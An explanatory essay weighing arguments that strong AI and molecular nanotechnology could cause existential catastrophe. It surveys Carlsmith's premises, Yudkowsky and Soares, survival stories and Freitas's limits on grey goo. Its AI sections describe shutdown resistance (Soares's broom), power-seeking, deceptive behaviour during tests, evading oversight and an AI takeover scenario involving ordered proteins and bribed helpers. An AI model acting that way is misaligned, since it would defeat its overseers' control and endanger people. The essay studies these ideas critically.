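# Strong AI and nanotechnology as existential risks: what makes the arguments for and against shallow or persuasive

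## What is meant by strong AI, nanotechnology and existential risk

Some researchers believe that strong artificial intelligence and molecular manufacturing could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Strong AI would do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Molecular manufacturing would use machines to build large objects by guiding reactive molecules into place, and nobody has yet made a system that does this. Since the 1980s, some writers have combined the two technologies in a single scenario. In the most famous version, an AI invents deadly microscopic machines. Critics dispute almost every part of this scenario. Some of the dispute is about words, because "AI", "nanotechnology" and "existential" each have a mild sense and an extreme one, and people can easily slip from one to the other.

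### Strong AI and superintelligence

Strong AI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Most researchers now call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Narrow AI, by contrast, handles one kind of task. *Superintelligence* means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. AI at the level of a competent engineer would give its owner the equivalent of one more engineer, or perhaps a million, but arguments that AI could cause human extinction usually depend on a machine far more capable than any living engineer. People also use "superintelligence" loosely, for systems that are brilliant at some tasks and ordinary at others, so an argument that starts with the loose sense and ends with the strict one is missing a step.

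Intelligence here means the capacity to get difficult things done. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, prefers the phrase "cognitive power" in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that "superintelligence" makes people think of someone who "went to double college" and fail to see the danger.

Philosophers also use "strong AI" to mean the thesis, attacked by John Searle, that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls a 1998 conversation in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle replied that this could not happen because the robots could not be conscious. Even if Searle was right, a machine without consciousness could still be dangerous, for example by designing a weapon.

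### Ordinary nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing

Nanotechnology in the everyday sense is any engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre. It includes coatings, carbon nanotubes and DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold themselves into a planned shape. The United States budgeted more than $1.5 billion for its national nanotechnology programme in 2015. In a review from that year, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy found no focused effort in that programme to develop molecular manufacturing, which it calls atomically precise manufacturing. Nanotubes and DNA origami do not count as molecular manufacturing because they do not provide a way to program the manufacture of objects large enough to see. The foundation knew of arguments that molecular manufacturing could cause a global catastrophe, but of no such arguments about ordinary nanotechnology. Progress in sunscreen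 or drug delivery therefore does not support warnings of such a catastrophe.

The central operation in molecular manufacturing is mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking chosen chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares explain it with toy bricks in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Ordinary chemistry is like shaking a bag of bricks and keeping whatever sticks together. A living cell does better, since its ribosomes (the molecular machines that make proteins) join small ready-made assemblies in a set order. Mechanosynthesis would be like placing each brick by hand. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle add in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that the machine would supply the energy for a reaction by pushing, even where the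 reaction would not otherwise go forward.

In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler, who did the most to develop the idea, described what such a system might achieve. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he proposed that it would position molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of a small atom, perform more than a million operations a second in each device, and assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours. Whether any of this is achievable is still disputed.

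An *assembler* is a hypothetical molecular-scale machine that builds structures, possibly including copies of itself. A *nanofactory* is a hypothetical factory, perhaps small enough for a desk, whose molecular machinery stays fixed inside it. Grey goo, the scenario in which self-replicating machines consume living matter without limit, would require something like a mobile assembler that can gather its own materials and energy from the environment. A nanofactory could not do this, though its owner might use it to make weapons cheaply. Drexler considers the mobile assemblers of his early work more uncertain than nanofactories, so an objection to them may not apply to nanofactories.

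### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "existential" its present meaning in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). The paper sorts dangers by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and by whether the victims can recover (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, for example, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning it would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

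Read literally, that wording might count a machine civilisation that replaced humanity as a survivor, provided it made good use of the future. A debate about AI needs a definition that mentions people, so *existential catastrophe* here means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence both among the causes of sudden extinction and among the outcomes in which some advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a tiny part of what was possible. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also be an existential catastrophe. A *global catastrophe* is serious harm on a world scale that humanity may survive and recover from. Bostrom's examples include a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, and he adds that calling such things endurable does not make them acceptable.

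An argument can show that something would be a catastrophe and wrongly conclude that it is an existential risk. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, for example, would kill millions of people and be terminal for the cities hit. Bostrom does not class such a war as an existential risk, because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. Similarly, showing that nanofactories would make wars bloodier does not show that they would cause human extinction. Sceptics can make the reverse mistake by showing that extinction is unlikely and inferring that there is little to worry about. Joy saw this problem in the estimates of extinction risk then in circulation, which left out the many "horrid outcomes" short of extinction.

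Bostrom uses "risk" to mean the probability that people should assign to a disaster given what they know, so a risk can be real in this sense even if the disaster later turns out to have been impossible. The standard example is the first atomic test, which some physicists feared might set fire to the atmosphere. Joy reports that a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million, and physicists later ruled it out. So pointing out that nobody has shown molecular manufacturing to work is not enough to dismiss the risk from it. But a chance of three in a million is also a risk in Bostrom's sense, so showing that a risk exists does not show that disaster is probable.

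### How the two technologies came to share one story

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced assemblers to a wide public, promising abundance and devoting a chapter to the dangers. In the passage that later writers quote most, tough artificial "bacteria" outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The book also discussed AI, which Joy remembered chiefly as nanotechnology's partner in curing disease. Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015) that *Engines* was written to a less conservative standard of proof than *Nanosystems*, which matters because the frightening passages come from *Engines*.

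The physicist Mark Gubrud discussed both technologies in a conference paper about war, archived by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler started. Gubrud's argument doesn't involve machines with goals of their own. It holds that self-replicating factories, or any arms industry that advanced AI ran without human labour, would tempt evenly matched rivals to rearm at full speed and to move first.

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a general readership in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products might copy themselves: "A bomb is blown up only once – but one bot can become many". Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large plants, but knowledge alone might be enough for these technologies, so a small group could do what once took a state. Joy acknowledges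 that physicists had earlier made a persuasive case that nanotechnology might never work. After a colleague reported that molecular electronics, circuits made from single molecules, had become practical, Joy returned to *Engines* and judged assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years". This was a large jump, since a molecule that switches a current does not build anything, and no assembler had been built by 2020.

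In a paper two years later, Bostrom ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction, but warned that the order was only a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and accidental grey goo sixth. He mostly treated the two technologies as separate risks, as Joy had. But in one scenario a human mind is copied into a computer, improved until it far exceeds everyone else, and goes on to "perfect nanotechnological designs". Here a superior intellect invents nanotechnology on its way to power, instead of human engineers developing it over decades.

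Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is the best-known version of this idea. It claims that it would not be hard for a sufficiently powerful AI with some channel to the outside world to gain overwhelming capabilities that do not depend on human infrastructure. In its example, an AI gets access to the internet, emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, and bribes or persuades a person who doesn't know the client is an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a primitive nanofactory, which builds better machinery. Then "The nanomachinery builds diamondoid bacteria, that replicate with solar power and atmospheric CHON" (carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen). Chemists use "diamondoid" for a small hydrocarbon cage with the carbon framework of diamond, but Yudkowsky uses it more loosely, for microscopic machines made of stiff, densely bonded material. The "bacteria" perhaps form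 tiny rockets or jets to ride the jet stream around the world, enter human bloodstreams, hide there, and strike on a timer.

Yudkowsky calls this scenario a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would probably find something better that no human has thought of. So he offers the scenario as an example to support a broader claim, not as a forecast.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Soares, relies even less on nanotechnology. Its takeover story deliberately gives the AI no general ability to manufacture with atomic precision. The supplement defends nanotechnology at length and offers the guess that a superintelligence would find something at least as powerful, but adds that this guess "isn't critical to the argument". If chemists proved that assemblers cannot work, that would rule out grey goo and the diamondoid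 bacteria and remove a third of Joy's case, but the main argument of the 2025 book would survive.

### A test for arguments on either side

Warnings and dismissals tend to fail in the same few ways, so one set of questions will do for both:

1. Is the claim exact? It should be clear which technology is meant, which kind of catastrophe, and whether the author is asserting a possibility, a probability or a near-certainty.
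2. Is every step there? A reader should be able to get from the premises to the conclusion without adding anything.
3. Does each step have support? Proof is too much to ask about machines that nobody has built, but a calculation, an experiment or an example from nature can make a step more or less believable.
4. Has the author answered the best reply, meaning the one that a well-informed opponent would actually give?

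A *shallow* argument fails to support a step that its conclusion needs, or attacks a version of the opposing view that no informed person defends. Its conclusion may still be true. A short statement isn't necessarily a failed argument either, because it may not be an argument at all. For example, Asterisk's *A Field Guide to AI Safety* quotes the Center for AI Safety's open letter: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hundreds of people signed the letter, including prestigious academics and leaders of AI companies. Their agreement is a reason to look into the matter, but the sentence contains no reasoning to examine.

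Here is a warning that does contain some:

> A superintelligent AI could design self-replicating machines too small to see, and they could kill everyone on Earth. Companies are racing to build superintelligence, so humanity is heading for extinction.

The first sentence is about what could happen and the second about what will. To get from one to the other, the writer assumes that the companies will succeed, that the AI will be misaligned (pursuing goals its makers and users did not intend), that the tiny machines are physically possible, and that the AI could get from a design to a working swarm before anyone stopped it. These assumptions are not absurd, and people have argued for all of them, but the writer has not. A chemist could reply that, as Open Philanthropy found, scientists have reached no consensus on whether molecular manufacturing is feasible even in principle. The writer does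 not answer this objection or offer another route to extinction.

The dismissal is no better:

> Chemists have proved that no machine can build arbitrary structures atom by atom. The idea that AI could wipe out humanity is therefore science fiction.

Drexler did not propose a machine that can build anything at all. *Engines* warns that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist", and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that the phrase "universal assembler" appears in *Engines* only in a section heading. Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted demonstration that molecular manufacturing can or cannot work. Even a proof of impossibility would not support the second sentence, which also assumes that an AI has no other way to kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that assumption, and the dismissal ignores them. However, in the discussion of *Diamondoid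 bacteria nanobots*, a critique by the pseudonymous writer titotal, one commenter argues that if people who warn of a danger always give the same answer when asked how it would happen, then finding that answer unworkable is some evidence against the danger. That is fair, but such evidence is far too weak to justify the label "science fiction".

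## The case that advanced AI could destroy humanity, premise by premise

The weak warning about nanomachines went straight from a race between companies to the death of everyone. More careful writers supply the missing steps. The shortest careful version, in *AI Survival Stories* by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity.

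"Extremely powerful" AI here means AI with the abilities it would need to threaten humanity's survival, which may or may not require superintelligence. Humanity fails to survive, in the philosophers' sense, if everyone dies, if the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if machines become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices about their own lives. Humanity would still count as surviving if AI systems took over the world's governments but left people a good deal of personal freedom. The argument covers the next few thousand years, which leaves far more time for scientific progress and accidents than a forecast for this century would.

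### Four ways to survive

Anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion, so people who expect humanity to survive have to reject at least one of them. Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories", each a way one of the premises could be false.

In the technical plateau story, AI never becomes powerful enough to be a threat because the science is too hard. Some people defend this by arguing that intelligence is a bundle of different abilities, so "smarter than humans in general" may not have a clear meaning. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the danger does not depend on AI being smarter in general, because millions of AI workers of roughly human ability, in charge of weapons and much of the economy, might be enough to defeat humanity in a conflict. They also expect AI to speed up AI research, and they suspect that the obstacles sceptics mention would delay researchers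 for decades rather than millennia.

In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Decision-makers would have to believe that the danger is extreme, judge that it outweighs the benefits, and find a way to stop together, since anyone who stops alone still faces the risks that rivals create. A serious accident might persuade them, as the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships. But a small accident probably wouldn't be enough, and a large one is less likely. The ban would also have to last for thousands of years.

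In the third story, alignment, AI becomes extremely powerful but has no goal that destroying humanity would serve. The AI would not have to be morally perfect or even care about people. It could be interested only in obscure mathematics, or it could fly off to explore space. But companies have no use for such an AI, and if one left for space, its makers would build another that stayed. Companies want AI workers that promote the firm's success, often at other people's expense. An AI with goals of its own would also compete with people for energy and materials, and it might resist their attempts to control it.

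If alignment fails too, humanity could still survive through oversight, provided people can reliably detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy them. But every safeguard sometimes fails, including human supervisors, off switches and "lie detectors" that read an AI's internal states, and small risks add up over time. AI could help people improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect that new abilities will sometimes arrive before the safeguards catch up. Developers whose systems have been safe so far will also be tempted into building more powerful ones.

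Disaster happens only if all four survival stories fail. This framing usefully puts a burden on sceptics as well, because anyone who dismisses stories of doom as speculative must be relying on at least one survival story, which may be just as speculative. However, finding a difficulty in each story does not show that all four will fail. The case against oversight also depends heavily on the long period it considers, since a yearly risk that becomes close to a certainty over five thousand years may stay small over fifty.

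### Carlsmith's six premises

The claim that extremely powerful AI would destroy humanity packs a lot into one premise. Someone has to put the AI to use, its goals have to be bad, it has to act on them, and it has to win. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, separates these claims. In plain words, the six premises are:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion, that makes and carries out plans, and that understands what it could gain from power over people.
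2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such AI.
3. It will be much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways, in any situation it would meet, than to build AI that sometimes would but still looks worth using.
4. People will put some of this flawed AI to use, and it will seek power in ways that do enormous harm, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
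5. The power-seeking will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith sets a deadline of 2070, but the main reasoning does not depend on the date.

The argument starts with AI that can plan and that understands power, because such an AI could work against people who tried to stop it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not respond to the cleanup by planning around it. Some impressive software also lacks this ability. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans ahead, but it models only the game, so it cannot plan to stop anyone from switching it off. To support the claim that AI with this ability is possible, Carlsmith points out that the brain must fit inside a skull and that its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second.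 Computer chips run about ten million times faster. Speed alone does not make a good strategist, but the difference suggests that human ability is far below the physical limit.

Carlsmith does not assume that AI will rewrite itself into a superintelligence, or that one machine will rule the world. Many AI systems could together disempower humans, just as humans have disempowered chimpanzees without any one person ruling the Earth.

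Even if engineers could build AI of this kind, they might have little reason to. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to need strategic planning, and companies might prefer a collection of narrow tools. Carlsmith answers that many of the most valuable jobs consist of pursuing an aim in a complicated world, and that a collection of tools can together act as a planner. For example, a company might replace its chief executive with several programs. One proposes business plans, one predicts what each plan would earn, one predicts whether a panel of judges would find it legal and ethical, and one divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together the programs try to make money for the company, though none of them does so alone. Training could also produce planning that nobody intended. Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness, though, and would be substantially reassured to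 learn that planners have no special use.

Strong demand for AI planners would be no threat if engineers could easily make them safe, so the argument also needs the premise that this is difficult. The premise concerns misalignment, as when an AI steals its owner's money, rather than incompetence, as when it loses the money by misjudging the stock market. Engineers usually make bridges and aeroplanes safe by understanding how the parts work, testing them, and learning from accidents. All three methods are weaker for AI. Developers poorly understand how the systems they train work. An AI that recognised a test could behave well until the test was over. An AI that had escaped control could become harder to stop as it gained power, which leaves less room for trial and error.

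People might not use an unsafe AI, though. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would not fly, so few would die in crashes. A cleaning robot that killed cats would not sell. Simple warnings about AI leave this objection unanswered, but Carlsmith answers it by imagining a far more attractive product. Suppose scientists bred chimpanzees that were cleverer than humans and would design vaccines, weapons and election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees behave well in the laboratory but would seize power given a good opportunity. In a pandemic or an arms race, somebody would use them. As more companies and governments gained access to them, it would become more likely that at least one company or government was reckless, overconfident or afraid of falling behind.

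People might still bring unsafe AI under control after it is in use. Humanity would survive an accident that did a trillion dollars of damage, and governments might respond with bans and treaties. They have already held back from human cloning, and several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents. Carlsmith believes such corrections could well be enough. But they could fail if AI improved too quickly, or if the repairs only hid the fault. For example, developers who penalise an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would catch. Warnings also do not guarantee action. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and climate change was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote.

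The last premise is that permanently losing power would be a catastrophe for humans. Someone could object that any sufficiently intelligent machine would come to see what is right and create a wonderful future. Carlsmith rejects this objection, and adds that if sharing power with AI is the right path, people should choose it deliberately instead of having it forced on them. Cappelen and colleagues count a world in which machines govern forever while people live freely as a survival story, but it is a catastrophe under Carlsmith's argument. Two people could therefore agree about what will happen and still disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity.

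### How a harmless goal could become dangerous

Carlsmith's doubt that intelligence brings wisdom fits the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom claimed that, in principle, a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. For example, a program built to lose at chess will get better at losing as it gets more intelligent. It will not come to believe that winning is objectively right, or give up chess to fight poverty.

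The thesis is a good reply to people who think a superintelligence would be too wise to kill everyone for something trivial. But it isn't enough by itself to justify a warning because, as Carlsmith notes, intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in practice, even if one could in principle exist without the other.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent similar reasons to seek resources, power and its own survival. Even an agent that does not value these for their own sake would find them useful for almost any goal. This explains why so many different goals could be dangerous.

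Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, used an example from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose Mickey programs the broom with a score, *U*, which is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Adding more water to a full cauldron does not raise *U*. For each action *a* the broom could take, the program estimates the expected score, E[*U* | *a*], and then carries out the action with the highest estimate it can find. Since *U* can only be 0 or 1, the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full.

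The broom fills the cauldron, and the program calculates a 99.9% probability that it is full. A person would stop there, but another bucket would raise the estimate a little, because the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Flooding the workshop doesn't lower the broom's score, because Mickey left flooding out of it. Soares sketches Mickey's own score, which would include minus 10 if the workshop floods, minus 1,000,000 if someone dies, and many other entries that nobody has written down.

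Then Mickey tries to switch the broom off. Suppose the program estimates a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron if the broom keeps working and 99.9% if Mickey switches it off. If the broom can stop Mickey, doing so gives a higher expected score, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

An obvious repair is to add an off button and give the broom a point for shutting down whenever someone presses it. But then the program has a reason to control the button. If shutting down is easier than filling the cauldron, the broom should get someone to press it, and if filling the cauldron is easier, it should keep everyone away. Soares considers a cleverer repair, which adds a correction θ to the score for shutting down:

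θ = (best expected score for filling the cauldron) − (best expected score for shutting down)

The broom now expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gains nothing by interfering. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, and would accept a software update that deleted the button's code. In 2017, Soares knew of no method that left the operator in charge, gave the AI no reason to interfere, and gave it a reason to protect the button.

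The example shows that a harmless goal can give a machine reasons for harmful actions, but not that real AI would behave like the broom. The broom searches widely through possible actions, pushes a single score as high as it can, and has no other goal that counts against resisting Mickey. Carlsmith avoids assuming that AI maximises a score, and treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could have exceptions. For example, an AI that ran an electricity grid might make elaborate plans to supply only one of two towns, against its designers' wishes, and never consider a plan to gain more power for itself. But this AI would have to keep overlooking something that would help it, and Carlsmith suspects that this would be difficult to arrange.

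The idea has some experimental support. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for hiding or for finding the hiders. The hiders still learned to take the seekers' ramps and lock them away. Controlling objects helped them hide, but this was a simple game in which nobody was trying to discourage it.

How strongly people are drawn to power depends on how hard it is to get. Carlsmith observes that most people never try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. For a sufficiently capable AI, taking power might be more like crossing the street.

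### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a far stronger conclusion than Carlsmith. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, a reader's post on the forum LessWrong, quotes their thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The thesis is conditional, so it predicts extinction only if someone builds such a system.

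The argument begins with how companies make AI. Programmers write ordinary software rule by rule, but modern AI is "Grown, Not Crafted", in the words of a chapter title from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers start with a network of numbers and use gradient descent to change them slightly, over and over, in whatever direction improves the network's performance on a task. Developers choose the task and the measure of success, but they do not write the AI's goals and cannot easily read them off the numbers afterwards.

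The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares was running when he gave the Google talk, gives two reasons in *The problem* (2025) why a network would have goals. The first is that companies want AI that pursues goals because it is useful. The deeper reason is that solving problems over a long period is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". An AI that could run a ten-year research programme would have to keep working towards a result and find ways round obstacles.

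Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Carlsmith gives the example of engineers who train an AI to escape from mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. An AI that wants to reach the exit and an AI that wants to reach green arrows will earn identical rewards. Nobody can tell them apart until they meet a maze where the arrow is not at the exit. The engineers rewarded the right behaviour, so choosing a better reward would not have helped.

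Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, but humans came to care instead about love, justice, good food and many other things that used to go along with having descendants, and they use birth control. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty food led them to a healthy diet, but then people invented Oreos. Better technology turned a small difference between what people wanted and what was good for them into a big one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar to happen when an AI that is helpful today becomes far more capable.

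The argument needs two more steps to get from strange goals to human extinction. The first is that the strange goals would not include keeping humans alive. In *The Problem*, MIRI argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, because humans could not survive in most of the states of the world it could aim for. The second is instrumental convergence. People use resources and might interfere, so a superintelligence would have reason to remove them even if it bore them no ill will, as builders do when they destroy anthills.

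Humanity would also have to get this right the first time. Soares compares superintelligence to a space probe. Engineers on Earth can correct a fault in the probe's software only if the antenna, the receiver and the code that installs corrections still work.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue most fully for the step that training will fail to produce the intended goals. A chapter titled "You Don't Get What You Train For" covers questions such as why an AI trained to be helpful would want the wrong things and how gradient descent differs from natural selection, according to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The evidence that selection can produce unintended goals is good. Humans are one example. Carlsmith mentions another, a simulation by the computer scientists Ackley and Littman in which trees protected evolving creatures from predators. The creatures became so attached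 to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them.

The evidence that an AI's goals would leave out human survival altogether is much weaker. Counting possible goals matters only if training picks among them more or less at random, and developers are trying hard to direct the process. MIRI is right that not knowing a superintelligence's goals would not make good outcomes as likely as bad ones, but it does not make bad ones nearly certain either. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes a reading list of critiques since written of the book, by Carlsmith and others.

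The claim that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence rests more on analogy and storytelling. According to the LessWrong review, each chapter opens with a parable, and the second part of the book is a fictional account of an AI outwitting and destroying humanity. Such a story can answer someone who cannot imagine how an AI might win, but it doesn't show that an AI would win, because the author decides what the humans do.

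Comparisons with other species are more persuasive, because humans did come to dominate other animals largely by thinking. But Carlsmith calls the comparison with chimpanzees "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. Humans also have a great deal of say in how AI develops, which chimpanzees never had over human evolution.

Yudkowsky and Soares, much like Carlsmith, point to the race between laboratories to explain why anyone would build such a thing. They don't need Carlsmith's last premise, since nobody has to be persuaded that everyone's death would be a catastrophe. But they must prove more about the conflict itself, because machines could take power from people without killing them.

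### What a complete argument must establish

The list below combines these versions. To show that AI could destroy humanity, a writer must make it credible that all the items could be true together. To show that AI will do so, the writer must establish every item or offer another route to the same outcome. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turns Carlsmith's premises into separate claims and adds one of the items, that some AI systems will know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use.

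1. **Ability.** AI will become capable enough, through superintelligence or sheer numbers, to overcome people who are trying to stop it.
2. **Planning.** This AI will pursue goals over long periods, understand how power would help, and know enough about its own situation to tell a test from the real thing.
3. **Demand.** People will build it, even if safer tools could do much of the work, and will not agree to stop.
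4. **Goals.** Training will give it goals that conflict with human survival or freedom. Goals that merely differ from what the developers intended are not enough.
5. **Motive.** In the circumstances the AI actually faces, seizing power will serve those goals better than cooperating, and the AI will act accordingly.
6. **Release.** Developers will fail to notice the problem in time or will use the AI anyway, unless it escapes before they decide.
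7. **Failure of correction.** Neither people nor the AI systems on their side will be able to contain the damage.
8. **Outcome.** The result will be an existential catastrophe, not merely a global one.

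## The case that nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe

Molecular manufacturing could be dangerous without any AI, because people would decide what to make with it. The best-known danger is grey goo, in which self-copying machines run out of control, but Drexler, who made it famous, came to worry more about war. Both fears depend on the idea that a nanofactory could build another nanofactory within hours.

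### The factory in *Nanosystems*

Drexler's proposed factory would take in a solution of small organic molecules. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, machinery at the entrance would sort and orient the molecules, and mills would then press them together into blocks about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Robot arms would join these blocks into bigger ones, bigger arms would join those, and after ten stages a one-kilogram object about 20 centimetres across would come out. Ten stages are enough because each one combines so many parts. Drexler reckons that if robots built a car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots built each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and so on, only ten levels would separate the car from molecules.

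The machinery could work fast because its parts are small. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler describes molecules spaced one nanometre apart and moving at ten centimetres a second. At that speed, which is slow by everyday standards, 100 million molecules would pass a given point every second.

Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists the main performance figures from *Nanosystems*. Besides making the one-kilogram object in under three hours, they include materials with a tensile strength of 50 billion pascals, far higher than steel's, and computers that perform 10¹⁶ instructions a second for each watt of power. The most important figure for the risk is the time in which production systems could double their own capital, which is under 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes. *Kinematic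 Self-Replicating Machines* gives an even shorter time of about an hour for a factory weighing about a kilogram to copy itself, if it could make all its own parts. All these figures are calculations for machines that nobody has built.

### Why grey goo would take longer than six days

Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, points out in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014) that a factory able to copy itself in a day could become a billion factories in a month. A popular calculation uses the shorter doubling time from *Nanosystems* and compares the result with all life on Earth. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated how much carbon living things contain. The database BioNumbers gives their total as about 550 billion tonnes, or 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms. One kilogram of machinery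 that doubles every 10,000 seconds would pass that mass after 49 doublings:

2⁴⁹ kg ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴ kg

49 × 10,000 seconds = 490,000 seconds ≈ 5.7 days

Starting with a gram would add only ten doublings, or a little over a day.

The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out almost everything the machines would need. The 10,000 seconds is the doubling time of a factory that someone cools and supplies with power and prepared chemicals. The popular calculation takes this speed from the chapter of Drexler's *Nanosystems* that discusses the manufacture of new factories, but omits what the same chapter says about feedstock, by-products and waste heat.

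Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, worked out how much several of these omissions matter. "Ecophagy" means eating the living environment. Freitas starts with a machine of about 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds, even faster than the one in the popular calculation. A single one could in theory consume all life in about two hours. Freitas then adds the obstacles to the calculation.

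Some of the limits on how fast self-copying machines could multiply and spread are weak. Living matter is about 23% carbon by weight, which suits machines made of diamond-like material, but existing designs also need up to 8% sulphur, and the human body contains only 0.2%. Waiting for sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a designer might find a recipe that needs less. Machines drifting on the wind would take about a month to spread around the world from one place, but releasing them in many places at once would avoid most of that delay.

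Copying errors would not stop the machines from multiplying either. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler's simplest assembler would have about 20 million atoms and might make one error in every hundred million operations. If each atom takes about one operation, nearly one copy in five would contain an error. Even if all those copies were useless, the population would still grow, but more slowly.

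Heat is a much more serious obstacle. Freitas uses Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of machines by foreseeable methods would release about 100 megajoules of heat, roughly the energy in three litres of petrol. In the last 10,000 seconds of the popular calculation, the machines would have to build 2.8 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of copies, giving off heat at about sixteen times the rate at which the Earth receives energy from the Sun. Freitas's equation for the temperature of the Earth's surface then gives about 300°C. Wood can catch fire at about 230°C, so the forests would burn before the machines could use them.

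The equation works because a hotter planet loses heat faster, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If *E* is the heat from the last doubling in joules and *T* is the surface temperature in kelvins, the shortest time the last doubling could take, in seconds, is:

*t* = *E* / (2.8 × 10⁷ × *T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

The second number in the brackets is the power of the sunlight, in watts. Freitas calculated the time for different amounts of warming and for machines of different efficiency:

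| Warming during the last doubling | Shortest time at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Shortest time at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | about 20 months | about 14 hours |
| 19°C | about 4 months | about 3 hours |
| 92°C (water boils) | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

The paper's best-known result, the 20 months in the first row, looks too long on Freitas's own assumptions. The calculation counts 100 megajoules of heat for every kilogram of living matter on Earth. But Freitas estimates that the machines could weigh only about 23% as much as that matter, and the last doubling would build only half of them. Counting only the heat from building that half cuts the time to a little over two months.

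The last column shows how much depends on efficiency. Drexler has suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might release as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would almost remove the heat limit. Freitas knew of no design that could reach this efficiency, and noted that plants and other organisms, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

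If the machines multiplied quickly, they would also create hot spots that satellites could detect, while slower growth would leave people time to respond. Freitas therefore recommends constant infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface, research on defences, and an immediate ban on building machines that forage and copy themselves.

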